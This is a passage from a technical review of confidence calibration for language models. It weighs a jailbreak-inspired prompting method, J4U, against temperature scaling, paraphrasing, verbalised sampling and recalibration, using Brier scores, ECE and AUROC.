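| 1.0 on every answer | 0.09 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 on right answers, 0.8 on wrong ones | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Going from the top row to the middle one improves only reliability. To beat the middle row, a method needs resolution.

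Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, show that the measure with the lower ECE can be the less informative one. They compared stated confidence with agreement among ten samples on 842 questions, using small Qwen2.5 models that got 28% of them right. After they adjusted both measures on separate questions, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033 and sampling agreement 0.068. Stated confidence had the lower ECE mostly because it stayed close to the overall accuracy. Sampling agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Always giving 28% would have had a Brier score of about 0.202, so agreement between samples contains useful information, at least in these models.

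The same comparison is less kind to J4U. On SynthPAI, splitting lowered Qwen3-4B's Brier score from 0.37 to 0.31, with an accuracy of 58%. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.58 would have scored 0.58 × 0.42 ≈ 0.24. The other models are in the same position:

| Brier score on SynthPAI | Repeated sampling | Splitting | ASCII art | Constant confidence equal to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
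| gpt-oss-20b | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The last column is arithmetic on accuracies rounded to two decimal places, and isn't a result from the paper. It assumes that the user knows the accuracy. But a confidence of 0.5 on every post would score exactly 0.25 even if the user didn't know the accuracy, and no method in the paper beat that on SynthPAI.

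Reliability can never be lower than the square of ECE. For Qwen3-4B, splitting lowered ECE from 0.34 to 0.23, so this minimum fell from about 0.116 to 0.053, a drop of 0.063. The Brier score improved by about 0.06 in total, so lower confidence across the board would be enough to explain the gain. Resolution may also have improved, but showing this would require the accuracy at each confidence level after splitting, which the paper's averages don't include.

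Resolution is unusually hard to show on SynthPAI because many posts contain few clues about the author's gender. An ideal method would give most posts a confidence not far above 0.5, so it would score only slightly better than a constant confidence. SuperGPQA would be a fairer test, but its published Brier scores are on a different scale and can't be compared with a constant confidence in this way.

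### Recalibrating with known answers

Anyone who has some questions with known answers can correct overconfidence without changing the prompt. The simplest way is to use the model's accuracy on those questions as its confidence in every answer, which requires few labels. If the true accuracy is 58%, estimating it from n labelled questions adds 0.24/n to the Brier score on average. With 25 labelled posts from SynthPAI, this constant confidence would score about 0.25, better than J4U's 0.31.

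Isotonic calibration is a better method because it keeps the differences between questions. It replaces each confidence value with the accuracy observed at that value, without reversing the order of any two values. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026), it cut language models' Brier scores by an average of 27.7% on data from Cameroon and 17.2% on data from Nigeria. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, made almost no difference on the same data. J4U's best average reduction was 4.8%, but on different tasks and with a different form of the score, so comparing these figures gives only a sense of scale.

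Isotonic calibration, like any rescaling of the sample shares, gives the same confidence to every question on which all ten samples agree. J4U could have an advantage if it breaks up that agreement more often when the answer is wrong. Recalibrating both methods on the same labelled questions would test this. The reliability term of the Brier score would then be close to zero for both, and any remaining difference in their scores would come almost entirely from resolution.

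J4U's practical advantage is that it needs no labels. Labels are often unavailable, for instance when the questions are new or only an expert could check the answers. They can also go out of date if the provider updates the model, or come from the wrong kind of question. On GSM8K, an answer that all ten samples agree on is almost always right, so a correction fitted there would leave Qwen3-4B's confidence nearly unchanged and would be badly wrong on Humanity's Last Exam. Wang and Zhang report that methods that turn phrases such as "I am not very sure" into numbers have a similar need for labels.

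But J4U doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Splitting worked better for Qwen3-4B and ASCII art worked better for the other three models, and a user needs some questions with known answers to tell which to choose. The user also needs them to measure how much overconfidence remains.

### Experiments that would decide it

Several fairly cheap experiments could show whether J4U recovers hidden doubt or just makes questions harder. (The obvious comparison with a higher temperature is the subject of the next section.)

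| Experiment | Result if J4U recovers hidden doubt | Result if it makes questions harder |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate AUROC and resolution from the existing answers | Both are higher than with repeated sampling | Little change, or a fall |
| Use random words on the hard datasets, with just enough to match J4U's average confidence | J4U has the higher AUROC | The two are similar |
| Leave out runs in which the model misread the drawing | Confidence stays low | Confidence mostly recovers |
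| Ask the plain question, but have the model decode an unrelated drawing first | Confidence stays high | Confidence falls about as far as with J4U |
| Repeat one version of the transformed question ten times | Answers vary as much as with ten versions | Answers vary less |
| Compare with the base model, where its weights are public | J4U adds variation where the base model was already split | No clear relation |

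The AUROC calculation should come first because it requires no new model requests. It wouldn't fully settle whether the added variation comes from real uncertainty or from distraction, since the questions a model has learned little about may also be the ones where a distraction changes its answers. But a clear rise in AUROC would make J4U useful in either case. Without that rise, lowering every confidence by the same amount could provide most of J4U's benefit.

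## Raising the temperature compared with changing the prompt

Raising the temperature is a simpler way to get more varied answers than J4U, because it leaves the prompt unchanged. If it improved confidence estimates as much, there would be little reason to use J4U on any model with an adjustable temperature. Biéchy and colleagues didn't test this, as they sampled all the open models' answers at a temperature of 0.7. In theory, relaxation should do better than raising the temperature. Other researchers have found advantages for paraphrases and added instructions, but none of that evidence comes from jailbreak-style prompts.

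### What temperature flattens

Suppose for now that temperature acts on whole answers instead of single tokens. A temperature of T then raises each answer's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Under the closed-form solution, the aligned model's probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β), so temperature changes them to

π_temperature(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/T) · exp(R(y)/(Tβ))

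A relaxation operator that raises β to Tβ gives

π_relaxation(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/(Tβ))

Raising the temperature and changing the prompt weaken the reward's influence by the same amount. But raising the temperature also flattens the reference model's own probabilities, which didn't come from alignment training. This gives the biggest boost to answers that the reference model almost never gives.

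Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.6, answer B 0.3, and each of 100 junk answers 0.001. A has a reward of 1, all other answers have a reward of 0, and β is 0.25.

| | A | B | All junk answers | Chance of any junk in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 65% |
| Aligned model | 0.99 | 0.01 | <0.01 | 3% |
| Relaxation to β = 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 19% |
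| Temperature 2 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 98% |

Temperature takes much more probability away from A than relaxation does, but none of the extra goes to B, the only serious alternative. Relaxation could also lower A to 0.61, but only by going almost all the way back to the reference model. B would then have a probability of 0.29, and the junk answers together would have 0.10.

Expected calibration error (ECE) wouldn't show that anything was wrong. If A is correct on 60% of such questions, temperature 2 gives an ECE of about 0.01 with many samples, while relaxation to β = 0.5 gives 0.32. Temperature scores better here only because it lowers confidence further.

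The confidence at a higher temperature also depends on the number of junk answers. If the reference model split the same 0.10 among ten junk answers instead of a hundred, A's probability at temperature 2 would be 0.79 instead of 0.61. Under relaxation it would be 0.92 in both cases. Raising the temperature can therefore produce different confidences for two questions just because one has more possible wrong answers. This matters most for open-ended questions, since a multiple-choice question has only a few options.

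### Telling two questions apart

Relaxation has another advantage, even with only two options. If p is the aligned model's probability for its top answer, a temperature of T divides the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by T. If the top answer has a reward of 1 and the other has 0, relaxation from β to β′ instead subtracts 1/β − 1/β′ from the log-odds.

In the earlier two-question example, relaxing from β = 0.1 to β = 1 gave the top answers probabilities of 0.96 and 0.54. A temperature of 10 weakens the reward by the same amount, but it divides the aligned model's log-odds of 12.2 and 9.2 by 10, which gives probabilities of 0.77 and 0.71. No temperature separates the two probabilities by more than about 0.06, which is too little for ten samples to detect reliably.

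This advantage would hardly matter with unlimited samples, because raising the temperature, like relaxation, keeps the questions in the same order. The advantage also assumes an ideal relaxation operator, which a J4U prompt may not be.

### One token at a time

In practice, temperature acts on each token as the model writes it. The formula for whole answers is exact only if the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, and the model writes nothing before it. For longer answers, the formula's result can be too high or too low.

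The formula can exaggerate the effect of raising the temperature. Suppose an answer starts with X or Y with equal probability, and X has one possible ending while Y has 100 equally likely ones. At temperature 2, the formula predicts that 91% of answers will start with Y. In practice the share stays at 50%, because the number of possible endings doesn't affect how the model samples the first word.

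It can also miss errors that build up over a long answer. Suppose that at every step one sensible token has a probability of 0.999 and 1,000 unsuitable tokens share the rest equally. At temperature 1.5, the chance of an unsuitable token rises from 0.1% to about 9% per step, and the chance that a 20-token answer contains at least one rises from 2% to 85%. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, but it can also correct some of its errors, so the effect on its final answer is hard to predict.

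Removing unlikely tokens before sampling would help. If the junk answers in the first example were removed, temperature 2 would give A a probability of 0.91 and B 0.09, close to the 0.94 and 0.06 under relaxation. A user who can set both the temperature and the cutoff for unlikely tokens could avoid much of the problem. A user who can change only the temperature depends on how the provider handles unlikely tokens.

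### How much a higher temperature has helped

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports the best result for raising the temperature. The largest language models tested, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training. Versions that Anthropic trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several sets of questions. At that temperature, an answer with a probability of 0.99 on a two-option question falls to 0.86.

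The conditions favored raising the temperature. The models chose among lettered options, so each answer was a single token and there was little opportunity for incoherent output. The researchers also had the exact token probabilities, which a black-box user would have had to estimate from samples.

Still, the result is a problem for the argument that relaxation is better. Under the closed form, alignment can have exactly the same effect as lowering the temperature. This happens if an answer's reward is proportional to the logarithm of its reference probability, R(y) = c · ln π_ref(y). The aligned model's probabilities are then proportional to π_ref(y)^(1 + c/β), and a temperature of 1 + c/β restores the reference probabilities exactly. Rewards could roughly follow this pattern if the reference model is usually right, since likely answers would then tend to get higher rewards. Good calibration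 on average doesn't show that raising the temperature restored the original probabilities for each question, but it does show that it can sometimes repair much of the harm.

Raising the temperature is less promising for questions on which a model always gives the same answer. Liu's single-cluster rate on TruthfulQA fell from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 40% at 1.0, but raising the temperature further to 1.5 only reduced it to 38%.

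If the top answer on a two-option question has a probability of 0.98 at temperature 1, it has a probability of 0.93 at 1.5, and the chance that ten samples agree falls from 82% to 49%. If many questions were like this, the drop would have been much larger than two percentage points. On most of the questions that stayed in one group, the aligned model probably gave the top answer a probability much closer to 1 than 0.98. Liu's method may also have merged some answers that differed in small ways.

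Liu also tried nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to a set total probability, here 0.9. The rate was 33.5%. Dropping unlikely tokens should make answers more alike, so the lower rate probably reflects another difference between the runs. Still, the result shows that the repetition isn't specific to one sampling method.

### Prompt changes and temperature in the same experiments

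Raising the temperature doesn't change how a model ranks the possible next tokens, but changing the prompt can. In an example from *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3 was asked whether the rapper Jay-Z will turn 60 before Kendrick Lamar does. It wrongly answered no, with a probability of 92%. It answered yes to two of four paraphrases, once with a probability of 94%. A temperature of 2 would have lowered the original 92% to about 77%, but no temperature could have made yes more likely than no.

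Gao and colleagues' method keeps the model's answer to the original prompt and estimates confidence in it from further samples, drawn with a changed prompt, a changed temperature or both. On yes/no questions, the basic confidence score is the share of further samples that agree with the original answer. The researchers tested five models from OpenAI and Google on four sets of questions. Raising the temperature above the starting value of 0.7 tended to lower expected calibration error (ECE). Drawing a random temperature for each sample didn't help, perhaps because many draws were below 0.7. Of the three kinds of prompt change they tried, paraphrasing gave the lowest ECE in more than half the cases.

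They let a small set of labelled questions decide which settings to use. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, they repeated this with five different sets of 30 questions and tested each choice on other questions:

| Times chosen | Temperature | Prompt change | ECE | Correlation of confidence with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | Paraphrasing | 0.082 | 0.690 |
| 1 | 2.0 | Paraphrasing | 0.102 | 0.670 |
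| 1 | 2.0 | Meaningless extra tokens | 0.103 | 0.672 |

The mildest temperature gave the best results on both measures, though the differences in correlation are small. Correlation is useful here because lowering every confidence by the same amount wouldn't change it. All the chosen settings combined a prompt change with a higher temperature, so the table can't show which contributed more. Across all models and datasets, the full method halved ECE on average compared with the baselines, and Gao and colleagues credit both changes.

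In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested temperature and prompt changes separately. They asked GPT-3.5 1,000 questions, took six answers to each, and used AUROC to measure how well the spread of the answers predicted mistakes. In one experiment, they repeated each question with the same wording at different fixed temperatures. The temperatures that improved AUROC also lowered accuracy. In another, they kept the temperature at 1 and paraphrased the question, added irrelevant tokens, or varied the system message, which holds the model's general instructions. These prompt changes improved AUROC without lowering accuracy, and paraphrasing improved it most.

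Cox and colleagues argue that a high temperature can produce misleading gains by smoothing the model's probabilities. That's a good objection to judging temperature by ECE, but smoothing every confidence equally can't raise AUROC. A more likely explanation for a rise in AUROC is that high temperatures cause new mistakes at random. These are easy to detect because the other samples don't repeat them, so AUROC can rise even if the model's old, consistent mistakes remain just as hard to detect. The higher temperature may also have revealed some real uncertainty.

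A user could avoid part of the accuracy loss from a higher temperature by taking the model's answer to the plain question at a low temperature and using the hotter samples only to estimate confidence, as in Gao and colleagues' method. The loss also isn't a clear reason to prefer J4U, whose two stronger transformations lowered accuracy on SuperGPQA for every model.

### Finding the right answer at least once

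Prompt changes have also beaten temperature at a different task. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often at least one of 100 attempts solves a problem. It tested GPT-4o-mini on HumanEval's programming tasks at five temperatures from 0 to 1.4. Higher temperatures generally helped, but adding varied problem-solving instructions to the prompt beat the best temperature-only result by 2.6%, and adding ideas from another model beat it by 1.3%. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so these gains are about four tasks and two tasks respectively.

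The content of the added text mattered. On MBPP, another set of programming tasks, the model solved 82% with the plain prompt and 90% with varied instructions. With the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" added, it still solved 82%. This fits the weak results of J4U's random suffix, although J4U's other two transformations don't add useful ideas either.

When Wang and colleagues took the most common answer to each maths problem, varied prompts no longer consistently improved accuracy. One correct attempt out of 100 is enough for the first measure, but a vote succeeds only if the correct answer is the most common. The voting result is the most relevant to J4U because J4U also takes a vote. More varied prompts could therefore improve its negative log-likelihood (NLL), which depends heavily on whether the right answer ever appears, without making its chosen answers more accurate.

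### Variety without right answers

Two other comparisons measured variety on tasks that don't test factual accuracy. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) used 7-billion-parameter models to simulate groups of people. In one task, each simulated person twice named the colour they associated with a word. The researchers tried temperatures up to 2.0 and also put different text before the question: a description of a person, an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, or a Wikipedia sentence with its words scrambled.

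Changing the prompt had a larger estimated effect on diversity (0.294) than changing the temperature (0.093). In a second task, about which animals or politicians are most alike, both effects were tiny (0.019 for prompts and −0.018 for temperature). Unrelated and scrambled sentences had a larger effect than the descriptions of people. Switching from one kind of text to another isn't comparable with a step in temperature, so the estimates of 0.294 and 0.093 don't show that prompts are three times as powerful. At high temperatures, some models gave too many invalid answers for the researchers to analyse.

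The colour measure favours changing the prompt over raising the temperature. It compares how much people differ from each other with how much one person varies between two answers. If only the temperature changes, all the simulated people draw their answers from the same distribution, so there are no lasting differences between them.

The same distinction matters for J4U, because an ideal relaxation operator would add variation only among answers to the same version of the prompt, as temperature does. Scrambled sentences evidently added differences between the answers to different versions, so the greater variety they produced is not evidence that they undid alignment.

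Both methods work poorly when the model's distribution is badly wrong. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked models to draw random outcomes from a distribution described in the prompt. When the prompt said that a coin lands heads with a probability of 0.005, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 0.678. Raising the temperature can't bring this below 0.5, because it never changes which side is more likely. A different prompt could, but prompting had little success. The best method that didn't involve further training removed only 19% of the error, and larger models were no better than this small one. Training the model to match the stated probabilities reduced the error much more.

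### The missing test of J4U

Biéchy and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the missing comparison more important. On a two-option question, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raises an answer probability of 0.90 to 0.96, and the chance that all ten samples give that answer rises from 35% to 65%. J4U and repeated sampling used the same temperature, so their comparison was fair. But someone running an open model can choose another temperature, and sampling at 1.0 might have removed some of the overconfidence without any change to the prompt.

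Researchers could test this directly by repeating the plain questions at temperatures from 0.7 to perhaps 2.0. They could then find the temperature at which average confidence matches J4U's and compare accuracy and AUROC. If J4U had no advantage at that temperature, there would be little reason to use it on models with an adjustable temperature. Researchers would need to choose the temperature on separate questions, to avoid picking a setting that did best by chance. The test would take fairly little computing power, because each of the three open models runs on a single graphics processor.

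In theory, raising the temperature should work relatively well on multiple-choice questions, where the options limit nonsensical answers, and worse on open-ended ones. J4U should have its clearest advantage on questions where the aligned model is almost certain but the reference model wasn't. If J4U mostly works by making questions harder to read, there is no reason to expect this pattern.

### Models without a temperature setting

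Users of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 4.7 can't change the temperature, so raising it isn't an alternative to changing the prompt. Some older services limited the range. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the temperature of OpenAI's models could go up to 2, but Google's interface capped its PaLM models at 1. With a cap of 1, a user can sample from the model's own probabilities but can't flatten them.

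Biéchy and colleagues set Luna's reasoning effort instead of its temperature. Reasoning effort controls how much the model reasons before it answers, so it doesn't replace temperature. They also couldn't know what temperature the model was using. Luna's results therefore compare J4U with the only kind of repeated sampling available to a customer, which is the right comparison for practical purposes.

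J4U helped Luna, a closed model, less than it helped the open models. Users of open models can instead raise the temperature, read the token probabilities directly, or mix the model with its reference if the reference is public. The case for J4U would be much stronger if it worked as well on closed models as it did on Qwen3-4B.

### Using both

A user who can adjust the temperature could combine a small increase with a prompt change. In the first example, relaxing β from 0.25 to 0.4 and then sampling at a temperature of 1.25 weakens the reward as much as either method did alone, because 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5. The junk answers get 7% of the probability, compared with 34% when raising the temperature alone and 2% when relaxing β alone.

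Some evidence supports combining temperature with other kinds of prompt change. Wang and colleagues found that their prompt changes improved on direct sampling at each temperature they tried, and Gao and colleagues got their best results for GPT-4 by paraphrasing at a temperature of 1.0. For the open models, the obvious first step would be to run J4U at 1.0 instead of 0.7 and compare it with plain repeated sampling at 1.0.

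## Paraphrasing and other prompt changes that are not jailbreaks

J4U wouldn't need jailbreaks if ordinary rewording restored the same variation. The best evidence that it can is a comparison in which paraphrasing improved an aligned model's confidence estimates but hardly changed its base model's. Rewording did much worse on the reasoning models in the J4U experiment, partly because some reworded questions seem to have lost their meaning.

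### Sampling across wordings

Paraphrase sampling adds one stage to repeated sampling:

1. Have a language model write several versions of the question that mean the same thing.
2. Ask each version one or more times.
3. Pool all the answers and measure how much they vary.

Cox and colleagues, for example, rephrase "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" The pooled answers estimate the model's distribution over answers, averaged equally across the wordings.

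Suppose an aligned model gives answer A a probability of 0.98 on seven out of ten wordings of a question, and gives B the same probability on the other three. Repeating any one wording will produce almost complete agreement, but A's average share over all ten wordings is only about 0.69.

The variance of the answers splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within a wording + variance between the wordings' averages

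If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the total in this example is 0.213. Differences between wordings account for 0.194 of it (about 91%), and variation within wordings accounts for 0.020. For free-text answers, Cox and colleagues turn each answer into an embedding and add up the variances of its dimensions, so they don't have to decide whether two answers mean exactly the same thing.

Paraphrasing can reveal a model's uncertainty without undoing any alignment. The model in the example still gives as narrow a range of answers to each wording as before, and its uncertainty is visible only because different wordings lead to different answers. An ideal relaxation operator would instead add variation only among the answers to the same wording.

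The experiments used trivia questions from TriviaQA and real search queries from Natural Questions. With 12 answers per TriviaQA question, GPT-3.5's AUROC was 0.835 when all the answers came from one wording and 0.874 when they came from four. Six answers to six different wordings also did slightly better than 12 answers to one wording, both on TriviaQA (0.849 against 0.835) and on Natural Questions (0.696 against 0.692). Adding a new wording therefore helped more than adding another answer to an old one, although the work of writing the paraphrases offsets some of the benefit of needing fewer answers.

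### Paraphrasing helped the chat model but not the base model

Cox and colleagues then compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with Llama 2-Chat, which Meta trained further with human feedback. They again collected 12 answers to each question, divided equally among one to six wordings.

| AUROC | Base, TriviaQA | Chat, TriviaQA | Base, Natural Questions | Chat, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
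| 1 wording | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| 2 wordings | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.783 | 0.711 |
| 3 wordings | 0.881 | 0.828 | 0.781 | 0.716 |
| 4 wordings | 0.881 | 0.825 | 0.779 | 0.729 |
| 6 wordings | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

With one wording, the chat model was 0.083 behind the base model on TriviaQA and 0.097 behind on Natural Questions. Using six wordings closed about half of each gap, though the base model itself gained almost nothing from the extra wordings.

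The base model's AUROC on Natural Questions started at 0.778 and rose by 0.001, while the chat model's on TriviaQA started slightly higher, at 0.792, and rose by 0.044, so a lack of room to improve doesn't alone explain the base model's smaller gain. Lower confidence alone can't explain the gains, since it leaves AUROC unchanged. This result, obtained without jailbreaks, is therefore better evidence of recovered information than anything Biéchy and colleagues report for J4U.

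This comparison covers only one pair of small models from 2023. The two models get different questions right, so their AUROCs aren't measured on the same mistakes. The comparison also can't show whether reinforcement learning or the supervised training before it caused the difference. Paraphrasing may have helped the chat model just by breaking ties between questions on which all 12 answers would otherwise have agreed.

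A second finding, that the chat model is more sensitive to wording than the base model, could come from the formula used to measure it, even if both models were equally sensitive. The finding rests on the share of the variance that is between wordings, which on TriviaQA with two wordings was 38.0% for the chat model and 34.0% for the base model. A small constant in the formula sets this share to exactly 50% whenever all the answers agree, which probably happens on more questions for the chat model. The constant could also explain why the gap between the models shrinks from 4.0 points to 0.7 as the number of wordings rises to six, because the share expected from a model that ignores wording also rises to 50%.

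### Four ways to reword a question

*Just rephrase it!*, by Yang, Chen and Pitas, had already tested four kinds of rewording in 2024. The model always gave its most likely answer, so all the variation came from the rewritten questions. These are the results for Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions:

| | What changes | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, one answer | Nothing | 74% | 0.26 | 0.50 |
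| Reword | Some words become synonyms | 62% | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| Rephrase | Sentence structure, and possibly some words | 56% | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrase | Often most of the sentence | 53% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Expansion | Added detail and context | 60% | 0.13 | 0.85 |

Synonyms and expansion worked best overall, but expansion can change a question's meaning. One question was which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food. The expanded version added that these changes happen "through enzyme secretion". This is a misleading hint, because the right answer is saliva and two of the wrong options are enzymes in the stomach and enzymes in the small intestine.

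The loss of accuracy varied widely. Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 67% to about 40% on an easier set of science questions when it expanded the questions, while Llama-2-13B lost at most one point on another dataset with any of the four strategies. On the easier set, every strategy cut Mistral-7B's ECE from 0.134 to 0.045 or less but made its Brier score worse. The model's confidence matched its accuracy better partly because it got more questions wrong.

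Yang, Chen and Pitas also offer a theory of why rewording works. Suppose a model chooses between A and B, and A's internal score is higher by a margin m. The model's probability of A is then 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Each rewording adds random noise to the margin, and the answer changes if the noise reverses it. If the noise follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 1, the share of rewordings that still produce A is also 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). A black-box user, who can't see the model's probability of A, can therefore estimate it by counting answers.

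This is useful, but it reveals the aligned model's own probability, which training may have inflated. With a margin of 4, that probability is 0.98. Rewordings that double the noise would lower it to 0.88, the same as a temperature of 2 would. If this theory is right, rewording spreads the answers out without changing how the questions rank by confidence. That could still explain the chat model's higher AUROC, because 12 samples can't separate two questions whose top answers both have probabilities close to 1.

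### When rewording damages the question

For the reasoning models in the J4U experiment, rephrasing the question was on average barely better than repeating it. Rephrasing did worst with DeepSeek-R1-32B on SuperGPQA, where the entropy of the answers rose to 2.6 times its original value and accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.29.

Biéchy and colleagues suspect that rephrasing damaged the questions, and their set-up makes this plausible. The tested model did the rephrasing itself, at a temperature of 1.5. The SynthPAI prompt included instructions to reword the text and return only the result, but none to preserve the meaning. The SuperGPQA prompt was presumably similar. The answer to a graduate-level question can depend on one number, unit or "not". The answer options stayed the same, so a question that had lost a condition might no longer match any of them.

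The drop in accuracy gives a rough estimate of how many questions were damaged. Most questions have about ten options, so if the model could only guess on the damaged ones, it would get about 10% of them right. Under that assumption, a fall from 50% to 29% means that about half of all questions were damaged. The other three models lost at most three percentage points on the same dataset, so the problem probably lies in how this model rewrote the questions.

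Biéchy and colleagues suggest that damaged questions led to less constrained reasoning. That explanation fits less well with DeepSeek-R1-32B, whose reasoning rose in average similarity from 0.52 to 0.58. Perhaps the same confusion kept recurring in its reasoning. Reading a sample of the rewritten questions would reveal more than either measure can.

A user can limit the damage from bad paraphrases. Gao and colleagues' method does this by keeping the model's answer to the original question, and it also gives less weight to paraphrases that stray from the original. Wang and Zhang write its confidence score as

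C = Σᵢ s(y₀, yᵢ) · s(x₀, xᵢ) / Σᵢ s(x₀, xᵢ)

Here x₀ and y₀ are the original question and answer, xᵢ and yᵢ are a paraphrase and its answer, and s measures how similar two texts are. The weights are reliable only if s is, and two questions that differ by a single "not" can have very similar embeddings but opposite answers.

Rephrasing helped in some cases. It lowered gpt-oss-20b's ECE on SuperGPQA from 0.33 to 0.27, while ASCII art lowered it to 0.30. Both reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

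### Why the results differ

The results for Llama 2-Chat and the reasoning models don't contradict each other, because the experiments used different metrics. Cox and colleagues report AUROC, while Biéchy and colleagues report ECE, the Brier score and negative log-likelihood. Rephrasing might have improved the reasoning models' ranking of right and wrong answers without improving those three scores much, and J4U might have done the opposite.

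The questions also differed, and a technical problem with exact conditions is harder to reword without changing its meaning than a short trivia question. Reasoning models may also be less sensitive to wording, because they can restate a problem before solving it. Rephrasing hardly changed the average similarity of their reasoning, which fits this idea.

The J4U experiment also doesn't isolate the jailbreak element. Splitting a sentence into labelled pieces would be an unusual format even if nobody had used it to get past a refusal. A useful control would be an equally unusual format with no history as a jailbreak, such as a question written with one word per line. If it worked as well as splitting, jailbreaks would have inspired the method without explaining why it works.

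### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalised sampling* prompts the model for several possible answers in one response, with a probability for each. This produces alternatives even from a model that otherwise outputs "Paris" ten times out of ten. In an example from Wang and Zhang, the model assigns a probability of 0.62 to Paris, 0.18 to London, 0.05 to Berlin and the remaining 0.15 to "None of the above".

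Asking a model for several answers with their probabilities works best for tasks with many valid answers, such as naming a country in North America or telling a joke. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) compared several ways of asking for such answers and found that requesting all of them in a single prompt gave the most varied set. For a question with one right answer, variety is a poor measure of the model's uncertainty, because the model has to list alternatives even when it is sure. The probabilities are the useful part, but the model writes them as text, and they may not match how often it would give each answer.

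Wang and Zhang tested this approach in their evaluation of 24 black-box methods, published in June 2026. They used two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. The averages below cover three sets of open-ended questions. In the version called verbalised probability distribution (VPD), the probabilities must add up to 1 and the list includes "None of the above".

| | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
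| One answer with a stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| VPD, one response | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Stated confidence, combined over five responses | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| VPD, combined over five responses | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Inverse-Entropy, which also uses paraphrases | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| SteerConf | 0.83 | 0.16 |

A single VPD response did about as well as semantic entropy and the two paraphrase methods, which all need several responses. The ECE comparison slightly favours those methods, because some of them needed 50 labelled questions to turn their scores into probabilities. VPD had almost no effect on accuracy, which averaged 69.2% with one response, compared with 69.7% with ordinary stated confidence.

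VPD helped most where models were most overconfident. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it lowered the ECE of the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, from 0.64 to 0.20. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, GPT-5-mini was already about 95% accurate and well calibrated. VPD raised its ECE from 0.01 to 0.10, and combining five VPD responses raised it to 0.19. Asking for alternatives can make a model underconfident on easy questions, just as random words did on grade-school maths.

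SteerConf repeats a question under several prompts that encourage more or less caution, then combines the average stated confidence with how consistent the confidences and answers are. It had the highest AUROC by a very small margin, but its calibration was less reliable. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence was so low that ECE reached 0.44 with an accuracy of 96%.

Wang and Zhang conclude that no method is best everywhere, but that comparing candidate answers generally works well. J4U appeared three months later, so they didn't test it.

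### Presenting the answer as the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues change only the way the user asks for a confidence estimate. Because models give more confidence to answers that appear to be their own, the remedy is to present the answer as someone else's:

1. Ask the question and record the model's answer.
2. Start a new conversation, and put both the question and the answer in the user's message.
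3. Ask how confident the model is that the answer is correct.

The table shows how much lower ECE was when the answer appeared in the user's message. The first row is the average over six open models on the exam questions in MMLU.

| Reduction in ECE | Probability of the token "true" | Stated percentage | Words from "very low" to "very high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, MMLU | 0.098 | 0.179 | 0.261 |
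| Six open models, grade-school maths | 0.142 | 0.080 | 0.139 |
| Six open models, TruthfulQA | 0.071 | 0.063 | 0.080 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU | 0.077 | 0.087 | 0.113 |

The first column needs token probabilities, so only the other two can be used with black-box access. The effect varied a lot between models. With stated percentages on MMLU, ECE fell by 0.347 for Qwen3-30B but by a non-significant 0.020 for Llama 3.1 70B. The reductions for GPT-5.2 show that the remedy can also work on a closed model.

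The remaining error is large. The researchers asked for confidence in each of the four options separately, so the four figures should add up to 100%. They totaled 198% to 315% when the answer appeared to be the model's own, and 135% to 243% when it appeared to be the user's. A user could fix part of this by dividing each figure by the total, but would have to ask about every option.

It is also unclear whether the remedy helps tell right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report AUROC, and they saw no clear difference between the models' behavior on correct and incorrect answers. The improvement may therefore come mostly from lower confidence for right and wrong answers alike. The remedy can't reduce accuracy, though, because the model has already given its answer.

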